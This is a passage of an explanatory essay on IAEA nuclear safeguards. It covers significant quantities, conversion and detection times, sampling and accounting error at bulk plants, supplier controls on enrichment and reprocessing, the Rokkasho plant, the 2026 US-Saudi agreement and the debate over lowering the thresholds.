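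The booklet gives no derivation for the 75 kg figure, which is three times the figure for HEU. The definition of a significant quantity takes account of any conversion process involved, so the extra is presumably an allowance for uranium-235 that enrichment would leave behind. If so, the allowance is generous, because a factor of three implies losing two-thirds of the uranium-235, while a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves tails of 0.2% loses a bit under 30%. The same round figure also has to cover another route to a weapon, in which a reactor turns some of the indirect-use uranium into plutonium.

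The IAEA uses the significant quantity as a figure for planning inspections. People often describe it as the amount of material needed for one bomb, or as the minimum amount. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to both descriptions and argues that it is a planning figure. The common description has some basis, though, because the numbers for plutonium and HEU began as estimates of what one bomb would use.

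### How fast is timely?

SAGSI approached timeliness through the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the finished metal components of an explosive. This time depends mostly on how much processing the material still needs.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as pure oxides or other compounds, in fresh MOX, or in scrap | 1–3 weeks |
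| The same materials in used fuel | 1–3 months |
| LEU, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

In the second row, the time is closer to one week for pure compounds and closer to three for mixtures and scrap. The last row has changed slightly, from SAGSI's 1980 estimate of "order of one year" to 3–12 months by the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

These estimates rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already prepared. It has all the plants it needs for the conversion, hidden if necessary, and has tested its processes, for instance by making dummy components from substitute materials. It has also built and tested every non-nuclear part of the device. The estimates cover the time from the diverted material's arrival at the conversion plant to the completion of the metal components, so they exclude transport beforehand and assembly afterwards. Most countries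 would take far longer because they have none of these preparations in place.

SAGSI recommended that the detection time match the conversion time in order of magnitude. The IAEA specified a factor of one to three, rather than the factor of ten that "order of magnitude" usually means. For metal, that allows a detection time of between a week and a month.

The IAEA needed this latitude because the most reliable way to find out whether a plant is missing plutonium is to stop production, clean out the equipment and measure everything, which often takes longer than seven to ten days. A plant that had to do this that often would have no time left for production. In 1983 the IAEA estimated that four such inventories a year was the practical maximum, and that most operators would resist more than one or two. Full inventories could therefore detect a loss within three months at best.

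Inspectors covered the gap by other means. Cameras photographed used-fuel ponds at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months. Seals on stored material meant that inspectors did not have to measure it again. Where plutonium was moving through a plant, they checked part of the inventory at a time without stopping production, and at some larger plants they were present continuously. In 1983 the IAEA set its inspection goal for plutonium and HEU at two to three weeks.

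By 2001 the goal for this material was looser. The IAEA's glossary that year gave "timeliness detection goals" of one month for direct-use material, three months if that material is in used fuel, and one year for LEU and other indirect-use material.

A month is only just within a factor of three of ten days. It is also longer than the full range of conversion times for metal, oxides and fresh MOX. By the IAEA's own estimates, a fully prepared state could have finished components before a monthly check revealed the loss. The problem is smaller for used fuel and LEU, because their goals of three months and one year match the longest conversion times for those materials. Even so, there would be little or no warning if the state worked at the fastest speed the IAEA considers possible.

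Short detection times are a defence against abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once, so their value depends on whether a government would ever attempt it. They aren't needed against protracted diversion, in which a state removes a little at a time over months or years, because collecting enough material takes so long. The IAEA thought abrupt diversion even less likely than protracted diversion. A government that seized several significant quantities would know that the next inventory would expose it, and it could instead leave the treaty legally on three months' notice. Still, the agency expected more countries to become capable of abrupt diversion as enrichment and reprocessing spread.

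### How sure is sure enough?

The IAEA aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity with a probability of 90–95% and to keep the probability of a false alarm below 5%. It can't measure every container in a large store, so it picks some at random, and the target detection probability determines how many.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium. Removing one significant quantity would mean emptying eight of them. If inspectors open a random fraction f of the cans, and would always recognise an empty one, their chance of finding at least one of the eight is approximately:

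detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)⁸

| Detection probability | Share of cans inspected | Cans, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | about 6 |
| 90% | 25% | about 50 |
| 95% | 31% | about 63 |

Inspectors can have a 95% chance of detecting the loss without opening 95% of the cans, because finding one empty can is enough. The table includes a 20% row because the IAEA uses two standard levels in its sampling plans, which the 2001 glossary calls "high" (90%) and "low" (20%). The low level requires opening far fewer cans.

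The same calculation shows how the size of the significant quantity affects inspection costs. If the quantity were 4 kg, only four cans would be empty, and inspectors would have to open about 105 cans instead of 63 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Moore argues that this effect on costs makes any change to the quantities politically charged.

Real measurements are less clear-cut than full and empty cans, because a can might read slightly low when the instrument is slightly off. If inspectors treat every small shortfall as suspicious, they will catch more diversions but also accuse more honest operators, so the IAEA has to set the false-alarm probability together with the detection probability. In 1982 it carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. One statistical test per facility with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 25 false alarms. The IAEA used the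 5% only to choose sample sizes, and it expected follow-up work to rule out nearly all the false alarms. Its inspections found numerous anomalies every year, mostly printing mistakes, measurement errors and instrument failures, and it had resolved each of them.

The 90–95% detection probability applies only to materials accounting. Nobody had a satisfactory way to work out how much a camera or seal adds to the chance of detection, so the IAEA could not calculate an overall probability for plants that combined accounting with these devices, as nearly all did. Deterrence was even harder to quantify because it depends on how likely a government thinks it is to be caught and what it expects to happen if it is.

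### One significant quantity in four forms

The table compares one significant quantity of plutonium, in each of three forms, with one significant quantity of LEU. The MOX is assumed to be 5% plutonium and the LEU to be enriched to 4%.

| Form | Amount holding one SQ | Conversion time | Goal around 1980–83 | Goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 2–3 weeks | 1 month |
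| Fresh MOX | 160 kg of uranium and plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 2–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Used fuel from a light-water reactor | at least two assemblies | 1–3 months | 2–3 months | 3 months |
| LEU | 1,875 kg of uranium | about a year, later 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 year |

Plutonium metal needs the least work to make into a weapon, so it has the shortest detection-time goal. If the metal is in storage, an inspector can measure it, seal the containers, and then check the seals every few weeks, or every month under the later goal. Twelve visits a year is a lot, but each one is quick unless a seal is broken.

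Fresh MOX has the same detection-time goal, measured in weeks, but the goal is much harder to meet in a fuel plant, where the plutonium arrives as powder, moves through as pellets and scrap, and leaves inside finished fuel. In 1980 the IAEA expected these plants to take a full inventory four times a year, or at least twice if the operator kept very close control of the flow. This was far too infrequent to meet the goal, so the agency was considering continuous or very frequent inspections between inventories. Inspectors would work through the plant one stage at a time and compare what they found with what should be there.

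Once fuel has been through a reactor, its plutonium is inside large, intensely radioactive assemblies that inspectors can count. In a light-water reactor, the most common type, each assembly contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. The IAEA aimed to detect even one missing assembly within two to three months, a stricter target than the significant quantity required. It visited each of these reactors about six times a year, for a total of 10–15 person-days. Cameras provided most of the assurance, because moving used fuel requires a massive shielded container that is slow and easy to see.

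Some other reactors refuel while they are running and use thousands of small fuel bundles. For these, the IAEA applied the standard figures directly. It aimed to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium in used fuel within two to three months, and of 75 kg of uranium-235 in fresh fuel within a year.

LEU has the longest detection-time goal, and one complete inventory a year is enough to meet it. Even so, a large LEU fuel plant received ten or more inspections a year in 1980, two of them to verify the full inventory. These inspections took 50–70 person-days, around five times the effort at a light-water reactor, although the reactor's used fuel contains direct-use material and the fuel plant has none. Inspectors have to measure the plant's uranium as gas, powder, pellets and scrap, whereas at the reactor they can mostly count items. The category of material therefore determines how soon inspectors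 need a result, but its form has more influence on how much work that result takes.

For a few LEU plants the IAEA had to accept a detection goal of up to five significant quantities, because measurement errors at that scale hid any smaller loss. It considered this tolerable because a state would still need to enrich the missing uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, giving inspectors another chance to notice.

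### What physics left open

The IAEA wrote in its 1983 booklet that the four parameters "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that choosing them involved policy as well as technical factors.

Physics and chemistry explain why conversion times are shortest for plutonium metal, longer for plutonium oxide, longer still for used fuel and longest for LEU. They also rule out a significant quantity of a few grams. But they can't determine which bomb-maker an inspectorate should plan for, how prepared that bomb-maker will be, how much disruption to a fuel plant is tolerable, or whether a 5% chance of missing a diversion is acceptable.

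The IAEA estimated conversion times for a state that had every plant ready and every process tested, which is close to a worst case. It based the significant quantities on a fairly basic bomb. That is further from a worst case, because the nuclear powers' designs need less material. Both choices are defensible, since a country could prepare thoroughly for a simple weapon, but it would be wrong to call the system as a whole either cautious or lax.

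The same numbers also had to apply to every country, because the IAEA's Statute forbids it to discriminate between member states and its staff could not base inspections on guesses about a government's intentions. A technical definition can't reflect how much missing material would matter politically in a particular country. The IAEA noted that one missing significant quantity might have considerable political repercussions in one country without nuclear weapons and much smaller ones in another, and would hardly matter in a country that already had an arsenal.

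The IAEA could not afford to do everything it had planned. Its safeguards budget grew from $1.2 million in 1970 to $31 million in 1982, about $6 million in 1970 dollars. Even so, it carried out only 39% of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with treaty members without nuclear weapons in 1979, and about 54% in 1981. The IAEA maintained that it still largely met its quantity goals at most of the sensitive plants, and that it had made the cuts at the less sensitive ones.

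The numbers still weren't arbitrary. The IAEA judged safeguards by whether the risk of detection would lead a government that wanted a weapon to choose some other path than secretly diverting declared material, such as openly leaving the treaty or building an undeclared plant. Safeguards didn't have to stop a determined government from building a bomb, which inspectors have no power to do. An approximate figure can be good enough for this purpose, provided it isn't so large that a state could take enough material for a bomb and stay below it. The quantities are therefore more open to criticism for their size than for having been chosen by a committee.

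The IAEA's *Bulletin* reported in 1988 that timely detection and deterrence had become so prominent that some saw them as the overriding aims of safeguards. Critics objected that this diminished the basic undertaking in the first paragraph of INFCIRC/153, in which a state accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. A plant-by-plant test for missing significant quantities also reveals little about plants that a state has never declared. This limitation became obvious in 1991, when Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light.

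### The same quantities, less uniform timing

In the late 1980s the IAEA wrote the quantities and detection times into a detailed set of inspection rules called the Safeguards Criteria. The rules specified what inspectors should do at each type of plant, how often and how thoroughly. James Larrimore, the project's technical secretary, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the aim was to make inspections consistent around the world, and that the rules took effect in 1991.

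The IAEA has since moved away from that uniformity. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If a country has the protocol in force and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity there, the agency may allow itself more time to detect a diversion. The 2001 glossary already included this exception to the one-month, three-month and one-year goals.

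The 2022 edition has the same table of significant quantities and the same conversion times as the 2001 edition, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer has an entry for timeliness detection goals or lists the three periods. The IAEA still includes timeliness in the goals for plants it inspects under the Safeguards Criteria, and uses conversion times to work out what those goals require. Larrimore notes that the Criteria remain in use for some countries, including those whose agreements cover only particular plants or materials.

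The definition of detection time has changed too. In 2001 it was the maximum time that might pass between a diversion and its detection. In the 2022 edition it is an estimate of the time available to detect one step on an "acquisition path". An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. Taking used fuel from a pond, reprocessing it and converting the plutonium to metal would be three such steps. The IAEA now analyses the plausible paths for each country and sets performance targets for detecting activity along them. A target might be a given probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period.

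Inspectors can therefore have different deadlines for the same material in two countries, although the amount they look for is the same in both. In 2009 Larrimore proposed further changes, including a different timeliness goal for LEU in some countries and new definitions of the natural uranium and plutonium categories. Larrimore thinks the IAEA could still adopt them.

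## From 1974: why enrichment and reprocessing were singled out

In a civilian fuel cycle, only enrichment and reprocessing plants can make nuclear material subject to the strictest detection goal. Enriching uranium to 20% or more shortens its detection goal from a year to a month, and reprocessing used fuel shortens the goal for its plutonium from three months to one.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle their material in bulk, as a gas or in solution, so operators have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. The plants that can produce the material of most concern are therefore also among the hardest to check. Plants that make MOX fuel have the same problem, but they depend on reprocessing for their plutonium.

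### Losing plutonium in the measurements

The operator of a bulk-handling plant keeps accounts much as a warehouse does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, a plant's material balance would be zero, but in practice it almost never is. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists 1% as the expected uncertainty in the plutonium balance of a reprocessing plant.

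A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes a year of used fuel containing about 1% plutonium separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 SQs. A 1% error in measuring that plutonium is 80 kg, or ten SQs. At a plant that separated 100 kg a year, the same 1% error would be 1 kg. The error grows with the amount of plutonium going through the plant, while the SQ stays at 8 kg.

Limiting false alarms makes the problem worse. If 80 kg is the standard error, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 260 kg, or 33 SQs. If one SQ disappeared over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing had disappeared.

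Closing the books more often helps, because less plutonium passes through between one balance and the next.

| Balance closed every | Plutonium processed in that time | 1% error | Loss with a 95% chance of setting off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | about 260 kg |
| Quarter | 2,000 kg | 20 kg | about 66 kg |
| Month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | about 22 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | about 5 kg |

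A weekly balance has to rely on partial inventories taken while the plant is running, and the table understates their error because it leaves out the uncertainty in estimating what is in the tanks and pipes. The table also applies only to a sudden loss. To detect a slow loss, inspectors have to add up the weekly results, and the benefit of more frequent balances then depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel, so twelve monthly errors of 6.7 kg add up to about 23 kg. But if an instrument always reads 1% high, its errors don't cancel, and the total for the year is 80 kg again.

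Cameras, seals and resident inspectors can make an innocent explanation for a shortfall more believable, though they don't make the measurements any more accurate. If detectors and cameras cover every route by which plutonium could leave the building, and inspectors are present whenever the plant runs, 80 kg missing on paper is much more likely to be an error than a theft. But nobody can put a reliable number on how much more likely, a problem the IAEA had already run into by the early 1980s.

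This kind of monitoring works best if inspectors arrive before the plant is finished. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* explains that at a new plant the IAEA can check the whole design and install its own instruments before builders pour concrete around the pipes. After start-up, radiation makes some areas permanently inaccessible, and inspectors have to compromise.

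Enrichment plants are easier to keep accounts for. The glossary's figure for their accounting error is 0.2%, partly because operators can weigh the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride that enter and leave. A large plant might take in 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 36 tonnes of uranium-235. An error of 0.2% is then about 71 kg, just under the 75 kg SQ for indirect-use uranium. The bigger worry is that the operator might use the plant to make highly enriched uranium.

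### Rokkasho and the record at real plants

The 800-tonne example matches the size of a real plant, which Japan has been building at Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, since 1993. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites the Japanese power industry's estimate that the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. One per cent of that is 66 kg, or about eight SQs.

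Rokkasho has only operated in tests, so it has no record of accounting at full throughput. Japan's much smaller plant at Tokai has one, and it is not very reassuring. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that measurements at the plant since 1977 had found 206 kg less plutonium than expected, a gap of about 3%. A review later that year reduced the gap to 59 kg, still more than seven SQs, largely by allowing for plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed. The IAEA had no evidence of diversion, but accounting alone could not have ruled it out.

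Britain's Thorp plant shut down in 2005 after a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, which the operators took months to notice. The liquid had stayed inside a sealed concrete cell. The physical barriers worked, but the accounting lagged far behind. This is a fair argument for cameras and walls, and against a one-month detection goal based on measurement.

Rokkasho was originally due to be completed in 1997. By May 2026 it had been postponed 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and the deadline was the end of March 2027. The governor of the prefecture said the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, although the national government was keeping to the date. The operator finished explaining its design to the regulator on 8 June, more than six months late, and needed another three or four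 months to prepare a revised application. According to Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026), it was unclear when the review would end. In September the Japanese press still described the project as having no clear path forward.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises the operator's plan from January. The plant would extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. By the financial year 2030, it would reprocess 400 tonnes of fuel a year and separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, or 400 SQs. The neighbouring MOX plant would not make its first fuel until that year, so Japan's stock of separated plutonium would probably grow until then.

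### Power without reprocessing, but not without enrichment

Japan's experience also shows that nuclear power doesn't require reprocessing. By June 2026 it had restarted 15 of the 54 reactors it had before the 2011 Fukushima accident, although its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was still unfinished. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) describes two options for used fuel, disposing of it directly as waste or recycling its plutonium and uranium. Japan insists on recycling, but its immediate problem is storage, because the cooling pools at three of its power stations will be full within five years. Reprocessing would help with that, but so would more storage, and Japan needs a permanent site for radioactive waste either way.

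Giving up reprocessing looked like a much bigger sacrifice in the 1970s than it does now. As the IAEA recalled in 1983, many countries had planned since the 1950s to replace existing reactors with fast breeders, which can make more plutonium than they consume. Breeders would have needed reprocessing on a huge scale, so a country that gave it up would also have given up what its engineers thought was the future of the industry. Because breeders never took over, most of the argument that civil power needs separated plutonium no longer applies.

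Enrichment is different because most power reactors can't run without it. A few types, such as Canada's heavy-water reactors, use natural uranium, but the world could not give up enrichment without replacing most of its nuclear plants. A single country can give it up by buying fuel abroad, as many do, but it then depends to some extent on the seller. Countries that have never had to worry about a cutoff find it easier to say that fuel can always be bought. The United States itself has little civil enrichment capacity, and a US law will end imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028.

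| | Enrichment | Reprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | Natural uranium (indirect-use) | Used fuel containing plutonium (direct-use, irradiated) |
| Usual civilian product | LEU (indirect-use) | Separated plutonium (direct-use, unirradiated) |
| Do power reactors need it? | Most do | Most don't |
| Further enrichment needed for weapon use | Yes | No |

A reprocessing plant produces direct-use material in normal operation. An enrichment plant does so only if its operator chooses to enrich uranium past 20%, but the machines that make reactor fuel can also make HEU. Making fuel-grade uranium already takes much of the separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) needed to produce HEU. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal test, a plant is dangerous if a fairly minor change would let it make bomb material. Every enrichment plant meets that test, including one that has made only ordinary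 fuel.

So the line between direct-use and indirect-use is clear for uranium but not for the plant that enriches it. Inspectors can check the material very precisely. At a plant that has never made HEU, they can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for HEU particles, which would reveal illicit production. Where old HEU dust is present, the International Panel on Fissile Materials suggests telling it from new dust by its mix of isotopes or its age. But these checks cover only what a plant has already made, so a clean result is no evidence about what the government will order later. Governments that sell the technology also have to decide whether to sell it long before there is any dust to test.

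### India's test and the suppliers' rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India had separated it in its own reprocessing plant. India was not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA points out that none of the material was under its safeguards, so inspectors had not missed anything.

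The IAEA lists several other reasons for alarm at the time. Oil prices had risen sharply, and many people expected a rush to nuclear power that never came. Exporters had also agreed to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology to more countries. West Germany promised Brazil both in 1975, and France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant.

The main exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. The group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the IAEA published its rules, the London Guidelines, in 1978. Suppliers would require safeguards on a list of nuclear items and show restraint in selling "sensitive" facilities and technology, chiefly enrichment and reprocessing. If they did sell such a plant, they were to encourage the buyer to accept supplier or multinational participation in it rather than run it as a purely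 national plant.

The guidelines also tried to address the risk that a plant built to make low-enriched uranium could be used to make direct-use material. A country that bought enrichment technology had to agree not to design or operate a plant to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. Making the threshold for direct-use material an operating limit was sensible, but the limit was a promise and would not physically stop a country from enriching further.

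The United States went further. President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977, and the Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 sought to restrict the export and use of reprocessing and other sensitive technologies. The Act also required the United States to renegotiate many existing cooperation agreements, so it asked countries that had already signed contracts to accept new terms. The IAEA dates a split between the interests of suppliers and recipients to these years.

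### The fuel cycle evaluation and shared plants

In 1977, governments agreed to an American proposal to re-examine the technical assumptions behind their nuclear programmes. The resulting study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), ran until March 1980 and covered every stage of the cycle. It did not find a clearly safer fuel cycle that suppliers could promote while discouraging the rest.

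According to the IAEA's summary, INFCE found no easy technical way to prevent a country from acquiring explosive material, and no way to rank fuel cycles by their proliferation risk. It treated proliferation mainly as a political and security problem that called for better institutions and, above all, stronger safeguards.

INFCE's refusal to rank fuel cycles is easier to understand given the two routes to a bomb. A fuel cycle that avoids enrichment still makes plutonium, and one that avoids reprocessing usually depends on enrichment. But INFCE's conclusion was weaker than opponents of supplier controls might have liked. Someone could doubt any overall ranking of fuel cycles and still think that a country with separated plutonium is closer to a bomb than one with the same amount of plutonium in used fuel.

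One proposed solution was for several countries to own an enrichment or reprocessing plant together, so that no government could divert its output without the others noticing, and all of them would have a secure supply. The IAEA studied such regional fuel-cycle centres in the mid-1970s. None of the proposed regional reprocessing centres was built, partly because the host country could always seize the plant.

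Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared an enrichment company, Urenco, which still operates. Joint ownership lets each government see what the others are doing, but it doesn't stop the knowledge from spreading. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

A more modest version began in 2019, when the IAEA took delivery of LEU for a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. A country can apply to buy from the bank if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The bank holds roughly enough LEU to fuel one large reactor, so it can insure against a cutoff but could not replace the commercial market. Members remain free to build their own plants, which helped make the bank acceptable.

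### The objection from Article IV

Countries that buy nuclear technology have long objected that supplier limits break the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV refers to the "inalienable right" of all members to develop peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and it makes no exception for enrichment or reprocessing. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and opened their nuclear industries to inspection. A group of exporters then met privately and decided which peaceful technologies those members should have.

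The usual reply is that Article IV protects a country's right to develop the technology but doesn't oblige anyone to sell it. The right also depends on keeping the promise not to make weapons, and the treaty forbids exports of specialised nuclear equipment to non-weapon states without safeguards. This seems right as a reading of the text, but the grievance remains, because a standing policy of refusing to export enrichment and reprocessing technology fits poorly with the article's call for the "fullest possible" exchange. The grievance grew in the 2000s, when the United States agreed to nuclear trade with India, which had tested weapons and had never joined the treaty.

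Suppliers have chosen to set conditions on enrichment and reprocessing sales rather than ban them. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, agreed that an exporter should authorise such sales only if the buyer has comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. A buyer still working towards the protocol can qualify with other suitable arrangements, including a regional accounting system. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for tighter controls, notes that these guidelines are not binding.

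The technology has spread, but not very far. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a think tank's count of 14 countries now enriching uranium, nine with nuclear weapons and only five without. Supplier restraint is probably part of the reason, and so is price, because a country with a few reactors can usually buy fuel for much less than it would cost to make.

### The US-Saudi agreement of 2026

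The United States can ask for more than the suppliers' common rules require in its own nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The United Arab Emirates promised in its agreement to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing and to adopt the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* calls this package the "gold standard" and says both parties in Congress have long supported it.

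Saudi Arabia refused those terms for more than a decade, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement without them. It has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, and there is no evidence that it has broken its treaty obligations. But its leaders have said openly that they would seek a bomb if Iran got one, which is a major reason the agreement attracted so much attention.

The United States and Saudi Arabia will first carry out a two-year joint study, and uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched only if both governments then agree in writing. The initial limit is 5% uranium-235. A second study could raise it to 20%, the same boundary that suppliers set in the London Guidelines. The United States would not share centrifuge designs, but it might build and run the plant as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not enter. US law also requires American consent before a partner reprocesses material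 obtained under such an agreement.

Even so, it would be a considerable change, because the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a cooperation agreement (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). A black box also offers only limited protection, since knowledge could leak during the study or the licensing, and a Saudi government that fell out with Washington could seize the plant. Davenport cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could after ten years enrich on its own or with another partner. Such a term would make the study a much weaker barrier than it looks. Outsiders can't check whether the term exists, because it may be in one of two confidential side letters.

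The dispute over inspections is just as important. Saudi Arabia would not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, which 144 countries have ratified. A bilateral safeguards agreement would give the IAEA extra information and access, normally at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that this agreement leaves out uranium mining and some research, and gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites where they suspect illicit work.

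Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is less worried. He told reporters in September that for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing the agency would have powers "very, very similar" to those in the Additional Protocol, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*. In November he called the inspection terms "very satisfactory". This is some reassurance about the plants the agreement covers, but it doesn't address the objection about undeclared sites. That objection matters more for enrichment than for most nuclear activities because centrifuges are easier to hide than a reactor.

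Supporters reasonably argue that Saudi Arabia already has the right to enrich under safeguards, so a US refusal to help would not remove that option. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "multi-billion-dollar partnership", and an American presence would give the United States some influence over what the kingdom builds. Supporters also commonly argue that Russia or China would otherwise step in with weaker conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this, since neither has yet supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology and both belong to the suppliers' group. Russia also earns money by selling fuel for the reactors it builds.

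The effect on other buyers may be larger than the effect on Saudi Arabia. A country that accepted the gold standard did so partly because everyone else seemed likely to face the same demand. If the United States drops it for a partner that has threatened to build a bomb, the next buyer will ask why it should accept stricter terms.

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026 for a 90-day review. He had said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expected the agreement to come into force later that month. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and the new Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out.

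## Since 1991: the dispute over whether the quantities are too large

Critics have argued publicly since 1994 that the IAEA's significant quantities, 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235, are too large, but the IAEA has never changed them. Inspectors will use the same figures in Saudi Arabia as they do in Japan or Brazil, whatever access Saudi Arabia eventually allows.

### A request to cut the quantities eightfold

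On 18 August 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group known for its nuclear expertise, wrote to ask Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, to lower the SQ. They proposed cutting it from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 25 kg to 3 kg for the uranium-235 in HEU. In *Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called the existing values "technically indefensible".

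That summer German police had seized small amounts of plutonium and HEU believed to have been smuggled from Russia. Newspapers compared the seizures with a "bomb's worth" of 6 to 10 kg, which made them look minor. One of the deals would reportedly have led to the sale of 4 kg of weapon-usable material for $250 million. Four kilograms of plutonium is half an SQ by the IAEA's figure and four SQs by the NRDC's.

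The IAEA had said that only countries with nuclear weapons had the sophisticated techniques needed to build a weapon with much less than 8 kg. Cochran and Paine replied that American weapon designers had known how to do so by about 1950, and that much of this knowledge had since become public. Safeguards also covered countries with very advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, so the rule should assume a capable bomb-maker.

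Some of their argument doesn't depend on what a bomb-maker knows. A government could take material from several sites at once, so they thought the SQ for any one site should be well below the minimum needed for a weapon. They also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, since a bomb-maker could recover much of the lost material. The allowance is realistic in an estimate of how much material someone would try to acquire, but it raises the threshold and so makes inspections less strict.

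Their main example is a small plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel from about 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg gets stuck in the sealed equipment each year, and the operator can measure it only to within about 10%, so the uncertainty grows from 1.5 kg after one year to 7.5 kg after five. With an SQ of 8 kg, the IAEA would become seriously concerned only after about five years. With an SQ of 1 kg, it would have to ask for a shutdown and a full clean-out within the first year. In the four years in between, a state could remove another 6 kg and hide the loss within the measurement error. That is enough plutonium for six bombs by the NRDC's estimate.

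The nuclear industry read such examples differently. A fuel plant that has to stop every year so that inspectors can scrape out its equipment may not be worth running. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the *New York Times* that "the hidden agenda is to shut down the reprocessing industry." She said that refitting every plant to measure smaller amounts would cost so much that nobody would do it. Cochran didn't really deny a wider aim. He thought the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce, but wanted adequate safeguards wherever governments insisted on using it. His motives are irrelevant to whether 8 kg is the right number, though the cost Meigs described does affect whether anyone could enforce a lower one.

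The yearly accounting error at a plant the size of Rokkasho is already about ten SQs and would be eighty under the NRDC's proposal. In a book excerpted on acamedia.info, Lawrence Scheinman records that some supporters of safeguards had complained that even the existing goal was unattainable at certain facilities, and that keeping it weakened confidence in the whole system. The IAEA was thus fairly criticized both for setting a goal too lax to stop a bomb-maker and for setting one too strict for its instruments to meet.

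### The lower American thresholds

The US government was already using smaller numbers than the IAEA. By 1994 the Energy Department had lowered its estimate of the plutonium needed for a small nuclear weapon to 4 kg and allowed its experts to say so in public. Moore describes 4 kg as the department's equivalent of the SQ and attributes the difference to the department's assumptions about the adversary.

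The table adds the amounts at which the United States required its strictest security and accounting in 1995, as Cochran and Paine list them.

| Threshold | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| Energy Department, equivalent of an SQ | 4 kg | – |
| Energy Department, strictest security for oxides and solutions | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Energy Department, strictest security for metal and similar forms | 2 kg | 5 kg |
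| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, strictest security at licensed companies | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| NRDC proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg |

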